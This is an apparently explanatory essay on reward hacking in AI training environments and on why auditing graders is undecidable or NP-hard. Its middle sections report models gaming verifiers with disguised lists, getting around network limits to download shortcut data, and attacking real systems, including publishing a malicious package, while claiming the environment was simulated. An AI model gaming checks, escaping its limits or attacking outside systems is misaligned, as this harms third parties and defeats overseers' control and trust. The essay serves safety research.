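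Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a stand-in of this kind under controlled conditions in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. For each of several toy trains, the model gets a list of facts about the train's cars, such as their colors, and is told whether the train is heading east or west. The prompt asks for a minimal logical rule that captures the pattern in the trains' attributes. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, train1 has a blue car and goes west, and a good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

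The usual grader for such tasks checks whether the answer implies "eastbound" for every eastbound train and for no westbound train. It doesn't compare the answer with a stored one, because people can write the same rule in many ways. If train0 is the only eastbound train, the answer "train0 is eastbound" passes. On a bigger task, a list naming all ten eastbound trains also passes, although it contains no rule and doesn't help classify an eleventh train.

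To catch these lists, Helff and colleagues graded every answer twice, the second time on a copy of the task in which all the trains and cars had new names but the same colors and other attributes. The rule about red cars still works on the copy, but "Train0 is eastbound" fails because the copy has no train0. An answer that passes the first grading but fails the second is a false acceptance by the usual grader.

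The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty. On the 250 hardest, three of OpenAI's models did as follows, with the last column giving the sum of the other two:

| Model | Answers with a real rule | Answers that only list names | Answers the usual grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

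The usual grader would rank these three models in exactly the wrong order.

Over all 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini gave no such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Models from the GPT-4 family and Mistral's Ministral models gave none. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behavior is specific to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The comparison between released models is weak evidence for this, because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Also, two of the three Olmo models they tested had this kind of training and gave no such lists. The third, Olmo 3.1, had a longer run of reinforcement learning than its predecessor and gave 13.

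Their training experiment is much stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, changing only the grader. In the copy trained on the usual grader, the usual score and the score on the renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. Then the usual score kept climbing while the other leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum of 10. In the copy trained on the renamed tasks, the gap stayed near zero. Comparing the task descriptions would not have revealed any difference between the two environments.

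(The renaming check has a gap of its own. An answer could pick out each eastbound train by a complete list of its attributes instead of its name. It would pass both checks, and it would still be a list.)

Some of GPT-5's lists were worded like a rule: a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, or that one. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign of pressure to conceal the exploit. A milder explanation is that the model worded its lists this way because the prompt asked for a rule. If so, the task description affected how the shortcut looked but not whether it was rewarded.

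### Graders that read more than their makers intended

A reasoning model works through a problem in a written *chain of thought* before it answers. Anthropic tries to keep this text from the grader, because a model that gains or loses reward for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its actual reasoning. In 2026 the company found that several misconfigurations in its environment software had exposed the text to the grader in some training runs.

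Such a leak can change which behaviors are rewarded. Suppose two episodes have the same actions and the same final answer, but the model's reasoning in one is "I can't work this out, so I'll guess", and in the other it is a confident derivation. A grader that sees only the answer must give both the same reward. A model judge that also sees the reasoning may well reject the first and accept the second. The model's instructions are the same with either grader. The leak affects rewards only if the grader uses the reasoning. The sorting environment's grader only runs three tests, so it would assign the same rewards even if it were given the reasoning.

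In its alignment risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that an error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes all came from tasks in graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to the investment platform Webull's summary of a report Anthropic published in August 2026, the figure for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, is 2.7% of episodes, which Anthropic considers a lower bound. The share of environments with the error, rather than episodes, could be quite different, because developers use some environments far more than others.

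Anthropic is unsure how much the leak changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. Redwood Research's critique, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, also describes an earlier, separate error in the training of Opus 4.6 that exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. One author guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that these accidents are not the main cause.

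Redwood Research argues that someone could have caught the larger error by looking at exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes have the fault, the chance of missing it in 100 random draws is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. For a fault in 0.01% of episodes, that chance is 99%. Redwood Research also suggests automatically testing whether the reward changes when only the reasoning in a finished episode is changed. This test could reveal that the grader depends on the reasoning without anyone reading its code, but someone has to suspect a particular input before testing it.

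### Agents that can do more than the description suggests

In the sorting environment, giving the agent access to the test file made cheating much easier, even though the instructions and the grader stayed the same. Designers can also give an agent that kind of access accidentally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a review that used Claude Opus 4.6 to summarize several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the model's training and flag worrying behavior. In about 0.05% of episodes, Mythos Preview tried to get around the limits on its network access, and in about 0.01% it succeeded and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut on the task.

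More often, in about 0.2% of episodes, the reviewing tool flagged the model for a broader kind of behavior, gaining more access inside its environment after being blocked. For example, the model reached a command line from an interface meant to allow only graphical actions, or recovered information that the task was designed to hide.

Even at these low rates, a large training run can produce many successes. Xiaomi's run made about 25,000 attempts per training step, so a rate of 0.01% would mean two or three successes per step, and a rate of 0.2% would mean about 50. The rates also describe only the model's policy at the time, and the rewarded set could contain many more episodes of this kind.

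In another group of cases, the instructions were wrong about what the agent could do. These were evaluations, in which developers measure what a model can do, so no reward from them went into training. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in cybersecurity exercises from the same outside company. In the exercises, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret piece of text. Claude was told in all four prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and models broke into real systems belonging to other people. None of the prompts defined which systems were part of the exercise.

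The incidents occurred in seven runs and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that most Python programmers install from, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

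Anthropic's first account largely accepted that explanation. After a longer investigation, the company concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It still thinks the false statement in the prompts contributed. If a developer had trained a model in the same setup, with a grader that checked only for the secret text, the grader would have rewarded any attack on an outside system that turned up the text, even though the task description implied that such an attack was impossible.

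### Habits from other environments

Mythos Preview's training had another problem besides the honesty reward. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that didn't mention one.

A model has only one set of weights, so an update that strengthens a habit in one environment can strengthen it everywhere. The habit can persist in environments that don't reward it, as long as they don't penalize it. Suppose the agent in the sorting environment adds the comment "Note to the reviewer: this handles duplicates" to a correct function. The function passes the three tests with or without the comment, so both versions are in the rewarded set and receive a reward of 1. Training in that environment therefore neither encourages nor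 discourages the comment.

This limits what the rewarded set of a single environment can explain. No one could predict the notes from the sorting task's description and grader alone. They would also need to know what the other environments in the mixture reward and which tasks the model treats as similar.

Anthropic threw away three days of training and went back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from before the model had learned to write the notes and add too many caveats. It changed the environments before continuing. If it hadn't, the same rewards might well have taught the model the same habits again. In April it also froze all changes to its production environments for about a month.

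Notes to an imaginary reviewer are harmless, but worse behavior can spread too. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key. The model they started from never made unauthorized attacks.

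### What better wording can change

Perhaps developers should write better instructions. For example, they could forbid lists of names in the prompt for the train puzzles and specify which systems are off limits in the security exercises.

Better wording does change what models try. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, while a model that believes the now-false claim may take a working connection as part of the simulation. Anthropic also restarted Opus 4.7 from points partway through its incident and added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The model then went ahead much less often. The strict prompt in ImpossibleBench nearly stopped GPT-5 from hacking.

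But the effect is not reliable. Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers edited its transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built, where the only solution was outside the stated limits, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. These models always claimed, correctly, that the environment was a simulation before doing any harm, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network. During the training of Mythos Preview, prompting models not to gain extra access was "not always effective", according to its system card.

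If the grader doesn't read the description, better wording changes how often the model does something but not what it earns for doing it. The change in frequency can still matter a great deal for the result of training. Suppose that each update doubles the probability of every accepted behavior relative to every rejected one. A correct solution and a hack earn the same reward, so the ratio between them never changes, and both grow at the expense of failures. With some invented starting points, training then ends up here:

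| Task and wording | Correct, hack and failed attempts at the start | Correct and hack attempts in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Manageable task, loose wording | 20%, 30%, 50% | 40%, 60% |
| Manageable task, strict wording | 24%, 1%, 75% | 96%, 4% |
| Task beyond the model, loose wording | 0%, 30%, 70% | 0%, 100% |
| Task beyond the model, strict wording | 0%, 1%, 99% | 0%, 100% |

On the task that the model can do, strict wording has a lasting benefit because it gives the correct solution an early lead and the hack never catches up. On the task that the model can't do, only the hack earns reward, so it takes over with either wording. Hacks make up more than half of all attempts after two updates with loose wording and after seven with strict wording.

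Real training is more complicated than this. If the model learns to solve the hard task while the hack is still rare, a delay of five updates could be valuable. And if careful wording makes a hack so rare that it never comes up during training, the algorithm can't reinforce it. That seems to me the best argument for careful wording, but a developer would need to know that the prompt keeps every hack that matters from coming up, including the ones nobody has thought of.

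Helff's group reported results consistent with this difference between manageable and impossible tasks, although most of their results come from testing models after training. They counted 40 lists of names in the easier half of their difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half. Anthropic now tells outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution, because agents that can't finish a task as intended often look for another way.

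Moya and colleagues prove that if the prompts, grader, starting model and training algorithm are fixed, the record of training has the same probability distribution no matter which of the accepted answers are really correct. So the words of a task description affect training because the model reads them, but whether the model's behavior fits those words makes no difference unless the grader checks it.

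If a model judge reads the task description before scoring an answer, better wording can change the reward, because the description is then part of the grader. For example, Anthropic could instruct a judge of honesty to mark down needless caveats. The judge would still have to decide which caveats are needless, and the rewarded set would contain whatever it accepted, including what it accepted by mistake. Other developers word the prompt so that it permits hacks. This may change what the model learns from the hacks, but it doesn't change the reward they receive.

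Anthropic checks its environments before training for inconsistencies between the prompt and the reward, and reports that these checks found many problems but missed others. One way to remove an inconsistency is to change the description to fit the grader. To describe the train puzzles accurately, developers would have to ask for any text that implies the right direction for every train. A list of names would then be a correct answer, and the environment would no longer be much use for teaching a model to find rules. For a larger environment, the only complete description might be the code for the grader and for everything the agent can interact with, and a reader would still have to work out which episodes that code rewards.

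## Whether any procedure can decide what an environment rewards

An auditor who has an environment's code can find the reward for any single episode by running the grader on it. It is much harder to establish that, out of everything the agent could do, the grader never rewards an episode the designer would reject. No program can settle this for every environment by reading its code, for a reason that goes back to the 1930s, though companies that buy environments by the hundred would pay well for one. The proof is short, but it is harder to work out how much it matters for the environments people build.

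### The exact question

Suppose, generously, that the designer's intention has no blurred edges. A program $C$ takes any episode and, after a finite time, outputs 1 if the designer would accept it as doing the task and 0 if not. The grader $G$ also finishes on every episode. The question is whether

$$\exists\, \tau \in \Omega : \quad G(\tau) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ C(\tau) = 0.$$

The question is whether the environment has a false acceptance. A *decision procedure* for this question would be a single program that takes the code of any environment, together with $C$, and always stops with the right answer. The question is *undecidable* if no such program exists.

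A designer who had $C$ could use it as the grader and eliminate false acceptances. In practice, $C$ may require a week of an expert's time, or nobody may know how to write it. But having $C$ only makes the task easier, so if the task is impossible with $C$, it is also impossible without it.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. We can confirm that a program finishes by running it until it does, but if it is still running after a year, we may not know whether it will ever finish. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program finishes if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$, but nobody has proved the conjecture.

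The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. Suppose that someone had written a function `halts(p, x)` that always returns the right answer for program `p` and input `x`. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as an input, even to itself. We could then write:

```
def contrary(p):
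    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
```

This function loops forever if `p` finishes when given its own text, and otherwise stops at once. When `contrary` is given its own text, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will finish, and finishes if `halts` predicts that it will loop forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so nobody can write `halts`. The argument doesn't depend on speed or memory, so a faster computer would not help.

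### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that the same difficulty affects nearly every question about what programs compute. Suppose a tool could tell whether any given program sorts lists correctly. To find out whether a program $M$ finishes on an input $w$, we could give the tool this function:

```
def candidate(xs):
    run(M, w)
    return sorted(xs)
```

`candidate` sorts its input correctly if $M$ finishes on $w$, and otherwise never returns anything. The tool could therefore solve the halting problem by checking `candidate`, so no such tool exists.

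The argument works for any property that depends only on a program's outputs for each input and that some programs have and others lack. A program with the property takes the place of `sorted`, and the endless loop must lack the property. If the endless loop has it, the same argument works for the opposite property. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about the program's text, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines.

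The theorem also doesn't quite settle the question about environments, because it concerns all programs, including those that never finish. A grader in use always finishes, if only because of a time limit, and some questions about the behavior of programs that always finish are easy to answer. For example, running a grader on an empty answer shows whether it rewards one. The question about false acceptances therefore needs its own proof.

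### A grader with a halting problem inside it

Take any program $M$ and any input $w$, and build an environment whose task description reads "What is the capital of France?" The agent's only action is to submit a piece of text. The designer accepts "Paris" and nothing else, so $C$ is trivial to write. The grader is:

```
def grade(answer):
    if answer == "Paris":
        return 1
    if answer.isdigit():
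        return int(halts_within(M, w, int(answer)))
    return 0
```

The function `halts_within(M, w, n)` runs $M$ on $w$ for at most $n$ steps and returns whether $M$ halted. Because the number of steps is limited, the grader finishes on every answer.

If $M$ halts on $w$ after 5,000 steps, the answer "4999" earns 0, but "5000" and every larger number earn 1 and are false acceptances. If $M$ never halts on $w$, "Paris" is the only rewarded answer. The environment therefore has a false acceptance exactly when $M$ halts on $w$.

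A decision procedure for environments would solve the halting problem, because we could mechanically construct this environment from any $M$ and $w$ and use the procedure to determine whether it has a false acceptance. No procedure can solve the halting problem, so no such decision procedure exists. This kind of argument, which turns one problem into another, is called a *reduction*. If $M$ is the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the resulting environment is hackable exactly when the conjecture is false, and every test run so far would find nothing wrong with it.

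This grader is contrived, but ordinary environments also contain general-purpose programs whose behavior affects the reward. For example, a copy of a booking website is a program that takes the agent's clicks as input. Suppose the grader checks one value in the website's database. Whether some sequence of clicks can set that value without making the booking depends on everything the website's code can do.

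### Finding a hack and excluding one

Although no procedure answers the question in every case, a simple search finds a false acceptance whenever there is one, though it may take a very long time. The search lists all possible episodes in order of length, runs $G$ and $C$ on each, and stops at the first episode that earns a reward but is incorrect. If there is no such episode, the search never stops, so the search alone can never show that there are no false acceptances.

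The search can confirm that a hack exists, but no general method can confirm that none does. Suppose a second procedure stopped and reported "clean" for every environment without false acceptances, and for no others. An auditor could alternate between steps of this procedure and steps of the search. One of the two would always stop and give the right answer, so together they would form a decision procedure, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle proves the same result for programs that must never perform a forbidden action. Monitoring a program will detect any violation, but no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program.

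Roth and colleagues do the easy half, checking for known hacks, in text games where the hacks are planted. For each hack, the designer writes a function beforehand that outputs 1 exactly when the agent's action triggers the hack, so code can count the hacks without human judgment. These functions detect only the hacks the designer listed.

Even the easy half depends on being able to recognize a hack. Pérez-Acle also considers a program that must eventually answer every request. No finite observation can confirm that it does, because the next request might hang, or that it doesn't, because a program that has been silent for a year might answer tomorrow. The same problem arises in a coding environment if the designer wants functions that finish on every input. A function that passes all the tests but runs forever on some other input is a false acceptance, but watching it run doesn't prove that.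 Someone might prove it by studying the code, though no method works for all code. In this case no program $C$ exists, and the search described above can't begin.

### From trained models to environments

Most recent papers on undecidability in AI safety concern models, not the environments that train them. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) assume that a judge function can tell whether any output is acceptable for its input. They use Rice's theorem to show that no verifier can determine, for an arbitrary model, whether the judge would approve its output on every possible input. They explain that if such a verifier existed, someone could build a model that runs the verifier on the model's own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if it is "misaligned".

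Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study an automatic gate that decides whether an AI agent may replace itself with a new version. They prove that no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and nothing else, and they checked the proof in Lean. They acknowledge that this nearly restates Rice's theorem. They add that searching a list of proposals for just one improvement also fails in some cases, even if the searcher can read the code that generates the proposals. Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help, because if it were right at least two-thirds of the time on every case, an ordinary program could simulate all the possible coin flips and take the majority verdict.

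These results carry over to environments because the two questions have the same logical form. Melo and colleagues ask whether a check comes out right for every input to a model, and the question about environments is whether one comes out right for every episode. Each check takes a finite time, but there are infinitely many inputs and episodes to check.

The trick of building something around its own inspector also works for environments. We can replace the number rule in the Paris grader so that a number $n$ earns the reward if a particular auditing tool, run on this same environment, reports "clean" within $n$ steps. If the tool ever reported "clean", some number would be a false acceptance and the report would be wrong. So a tool that never clears a hackable environment can't clear this one, which is therefore free of hacks. Pérez-Acle uses this method to show that any correct rulebook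 for safe programs omits a safe program only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checking code.

An environment builder has no reason to do this, and the difficulty may be rare in programs that nobody designed to cause it. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the difficulty comes from adversarial design and isn't typical. But random programs are not much like real environments such as booking websites, so this result doesn't tell us how often a good auditing tool would fail on a real environment.

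Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, adds speed to the requirements. A verifier of trained models is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned model, *complete* if it never rejects an aligned one, and *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Agarwal argues that a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three. Checks on environments involve the same trade-off. A common check is whether the grader gives 0 to the starting state and 1 to a reference solution. This is fast and never rejects a perfect grader, but it approves many bad ones. A tool that rejects every environment is fast and never approves a bad one. If there are finitely many episodes, trying them all avoids both kinds of mistake but is usually far too slow.

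One of Agarwal's two reasons for the trilemma is that a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and two models may agree on all of those while differing elsewhere. This reason applies less well to environments. In Agarwal's example, a model takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold $\theta$, and it counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Models with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tries no input in that gap can't tell them apart. But anyone who can read the value of $\theta$ only has to compare it with 0.05. The argument therefore applies to an auditor who runs agents in an environment and observes their behavior, but not to one who reads the code, as the environment's owner can.

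The other reason is that the computation itself is hard, even for someone who can read the code. For models that can carry out any computation, Agarwal relies on Rice's theorem. For simpler neural networks the problem is decidable but *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of problems for which no one has found one. Agarwal tried a fast, sound method on a tiny network with 32 hidden units, which was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. The method certified up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive for the whole.

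### Tests chosen to suit the program

If a grader runs a submitted function on a finite set of tests and there are unlimited possible inputs, some wrong program always passes, as the earlier argument about sorting showed. For this large family of environments, a procedure that always answers "yes" correctly decides whether any wrong program passes. That doesn't help the designer, who wants to know whether the particular program a model has just submitted is correct.

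The earlier argument assumed that every submission faces the same tests. A more careful grader could read each submission and choose tests to suit it. Researchers in software testing studied this possibility in the 1970s. Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs "but never their absence" (quoted in Zhu, Hall and May, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, 1997). Goodenough and Gerhart replied in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) with a theorem about when testing can show the absence of errors.

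The theorem concerns a *criterion*, a rule for what counts as an adequate set of tests. The definitions below follow *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky, 1982). A criterion is *reliable* for a program if the program either passes all the test sets that satisfy the criterion or fails all of them. It is *valid* if, whenever the program has an error, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion reveals it.

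The bubble sort that stops after two passes shows how the two properties differ. Two passes are enough to sort any three numbers, so the program passes every test set that meets the criterion "one list of three numbers", which makes that criterion reliable but not valid. The criterion "one list of four numbers" is valid but not reliable, because the program fails on [4, 3, 2, 1] but passes on [1, 2, 3, 4].

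If a criterion is both valid and reliable, passing a single adequate test set proves that the program is correct. If the program had an error, some adequate test set would reveal it, by validity, and so every adequate test set would, by reliability. Later researchers noticed that, for any one program, every criterion has at least one of the two properties. If a criterion is not valid, none of its test sets reveals the error, so they all give the same result and the criterion is reliable. It is hard to find a criterion that has both properties and to know that it does.

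Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Howden asks for a finite set of tests that reveals an error whenever the program has one. Such a set always exists. If the program is wrong, a single input that exposes the error will do, and if it is correct, any set will do. But no algorithm can find such a set for every program. To see why, consider this submission to the sorting environment:

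```
def sort_list(xs):
    if halts_within(M, w, len(xs)):
        return []
    return sorted(xs)
```

The function always finishes. If $M$ never halts on $w$, it sorts every list correctly. If $M$ halts after 5,000 steps, it returns an empty list whenever the input has 5,000 numbers or more. If an algorithm could read this function and produce a finite set of tests sure to expose any error, we could run those tests and learn whether $M$ halts. So a grader that reads every submission must still sometimes accept a wrong program or reject a correct one, however long it spends choosing the tests.

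For narrower kinds of program, a few tests can be enough. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) examines programs in a small part of LISP that can only take lists apart and reassemble the pieces, with no loops or conditions. If two such programs, written without redundant steps, give the same result on one input whose elements are all different, they agree on every input for which both are defined, so a single test can tell a correct program from every incorrect one. The paper also proves that in a richer language, any automatic way of generating equally conclusive tests would decide whether two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can do for most interesting languages. According to Zhu and colleagues, the field then turned from ideal criteria to practical approximations, such as the share of a program's statements that the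 tests execute.

### One environment, a restricted class, a finite episode

Undecidability is a property of a whole class of questions. Any one environment either has a false acceptance or doesn't, so one of two programs, "print yes" or "print no", gives the right answer for it. A designer with a single environment to check might reasonably conclude that the theorem doesn't apply to their case.

The theorem does matter to a company that wants one tool for thousands of environments. For some environments, a proof may also be out of reach even though the answer is simple. Let $F$ be a formal system strong enough for ordinary mathematics, and let $M$ be a program that lists the proofs in $F$ one by one and halts if it finds a contradiction. The Paris environment built from this $M$ is free of hacks exactly when $F$ is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if such a system is consistent,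 it can't prove its own consistency. So if $F$ is consistent, the designer can't prove within $F$ that the environment is free of hacks, though most mathematicians would be confident that it is. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Gödel's theorem in a similar way to the safety of AI systems.

Avoiding the difficult environments altogether seems more promising. If a multiple-choice question has four options, anyone can check how the grader treats each one. Chow, in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, grants that the general problem of choosing tests is unsolvable and considers only control structures with finitely many states, for which a testing method exists. Melo and colleagues similarly propose building AI models from components with proven properties, or passing each output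 through the judge and replacing any it rejects with a harmless default.

They also recommend building systems that are certain to halt, so that verification becomes decidable. Halting alone is not enough. The Paris grader halts on every answer, but whether it has a false acceptance is still undecidable in general because the possible answers are unlimited. One example in their paper avoids this problem by also fixing the input length, since a network that takes $L$ bits has only $2^L$ inputs to check.

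Restricting the class of environments works, but it can exclude the tasks that developers most want. For example, a programming environment in which the agent could not submit loops would be easy to analyze but would teach very little programming. A less drastic option is to keep only the environments that pass a strict, sound check and discard the doubtful ones, which doesn't require classifying every environment correctly. Pérez-Acle similarly argues that a gatekeeper for programs needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, and may either admit or refuse the rest. Undecidability means that any sound check will discard some good environments, but this might be tolerable because individual tasks are easy enough to produce. The developer must still find a sound check that leaves enough useful environments, and the theorem doesn't determine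 whether one exists.

Real episodes are also finite, because developers limit how many tokens a model can write and computers have limited memory. With a fixed limit on everything the agent and the environment can do, there are finitely many possible episodes, so a program could in principle check them all. Strictly speaking, the question is therefore decidable for any environment a company could actually run. Agarwal likewise acknowledges that Rice's theorem does not apply to language models with a fixed context window.

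Melo and colleagues reply that checking a finite computer would take a much larger one, which would itself need checking, and so on. This argument is not very convincing, because a program that tries every case can be simple enough to verify in other ways. The time needed to try every case is the more serious problem. Pérez-Acle shows that even with a time limit, any checker that is always right must take about as long on some programs as running them to the limit.

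Gumbau Mezquita replies with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list exactly the statements in basic logic that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects and some relations among them, such as a list of computers and which ones are connected. A program can check whether a statement is true in any one finite structure by going through all the objects. The proof represents the complete run of a machine as a finite grid, with one row for each moment and one column for each memory cell. For each machine, one can write a statement that is true of some finite grid exactly when the machine halts. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that one can verify safety on a particular hardware configuration, but that no algorithm can do so across all finite configurations.

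Developers train on machines with specific limits, so they don't need a guarantee for all finite configurations. But they do change those limits, and a check made under the old limits may not hold under the new ones. Suppose the Paris environment contains a program that halts after 5,000 steps. If answers can have at most three characters, no number is large enough to earn the reward, and a check of every possible answer would correctly show that the environment is clean. If the developer later allows four characters, "5000" becomes a hack.

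A limit can also change what the environment rewards. Moser and colleagues give an example with a time limit on each task. An agent's first version solves all ten tasks, but too slowly, so its measured score is 0. Each new version solves one more task quickly, fails one that the previous version could solve, and is still too slow on the rest. After five updates, the agent solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five. Its measured score has risen to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen to 5. An automatic gate can decide without error whether each update raises the measured score, and it will approve all five.

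A limit on length even makes a perfect set of tests possible. If a model's answer to the sorting task can have at most 1,000 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, the model can submit at most about $10^{5000}$ different programs. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that for any known finite set of programs, some finite set of tests distinguishes all those that behave differently. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the number of programs, or about 17,000 here if the logarithm is base 2. A grader with the right 17,000 or so lists could therefore reject every incorrect sorting function the model can write, but the designer would have to know which lists to use.

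## Why rewarded behaviors cannot be listed in advance even when episodes are finite

When a limit on length makes the number of episodes finite, undecidability is no longer an obstacle for an auditor. The auditor must still find the rewarded episodes and recognize the ones that the designer would reject, and either task can be infeasible even when the other is easy.

### The number of episodes

With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the sorting task has about $10^{5000}$ possible answers. A billion computers, each grading a billion answers a second since the Big Bang, would have graded about $4 \times 10^{35}$ by now. An agent that writes 20,000 tokens in an episode can do so in $10^{100{,}000}$ ways.

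Even the rewarded answers are too numerous to list. Suppose a correct sorting function takes 100 tokens of a 1,000-token answer. The model can fill the other 900 with a comment, which Python ignores. Even if a tenth of the vocabulary would end the comment early, this one function has more than $10^{4400}$ rewarded versions. A bubble sort of the same length that stops after two passes has just as many rewarded versions.

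A huge set can have a short description. "Any function that returns the stored answers on the three test lists" covers every function that passes by matching those answers, whether it solves the task or cheats, and a reader can tell from it that a lookup table would pass. There are too many episodes to try one by one, but a better method might use the grader's code to skip nearly all of them.

### Searching with the grader's code

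Complexity theory can help assess how good such a method could be. A problem is in the class *P* if some algorithm solves it quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, whether or not one can be found quickly. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if every other problem in NP can be quickly converted to it, so a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

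The standard example is *satisfiability*. The input is a formula whose variables can be true or false, such as

$$(a \lor b) \land (\lnot a \lor c) \land (\lnot b \lor \lnot c),$$

which reads "$a$ or $b$, and not-$a$ or $c$, and not-$b$ or not-$c$". The question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Here one does: $a$ and $c$ true, $b$ false. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that satisfiability is NP-complete.

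Under some generous assumptions, it is also NP-complete to decide whether the grader $G$ rewards any episode that the designer would reject. The assumptions are that $G$ runs quickly, that an equally fast program $C$ reports whether the designer would accept an episode, that episodes have a modest length limit, and that the same actions always have the same results. The problem is in NP because an auditor can easily check a proposed hack by replaying its actions and then running $G$ and $C$.

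To see that it is also as hard as anything in NP, take any formula $F$ and return to the environment that asks for the capital of France. The designer again accepts only "Paris", but the grader is now:

```
def grade(answer):
    if answer == "Paris":
        return 1
    return int(satisfies(F, answer))
```

The function `satisfies` takes a string of 0s and 1s, one for each variable, and returns whether they make $F$ true. With the formula above, only "101" and "010" earn the reward. If we add the conditions $(a \lor \lnot b)$ and $(\lnot a \lor b)$, those two strings also fail, so the environment has no false acceptances. In general, the environment has a false acceptance exactly when $F$ is satisfiable. A tool that could quickly audit every environment of this kind would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly. The designer's intention is trivial in this example, so the only difficulty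 is finding the hack. A formula with 300 variables has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ strings to try.

This argument holds only if P ≠ NP. Researchers generally think this is true, but the question was still open on December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The week before, Anthropic and OpenAI had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this proof does not provide a technique for resolving P versus NP.

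Being NP-complete also means less than it once seemed to. Many results in the field relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that satisfiability with three variables per condition takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for $n$ variables and some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's running time as

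$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

for a formula with $m$ conditions. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the satisfying assignments, which in the Paris environment means counting the hacks.

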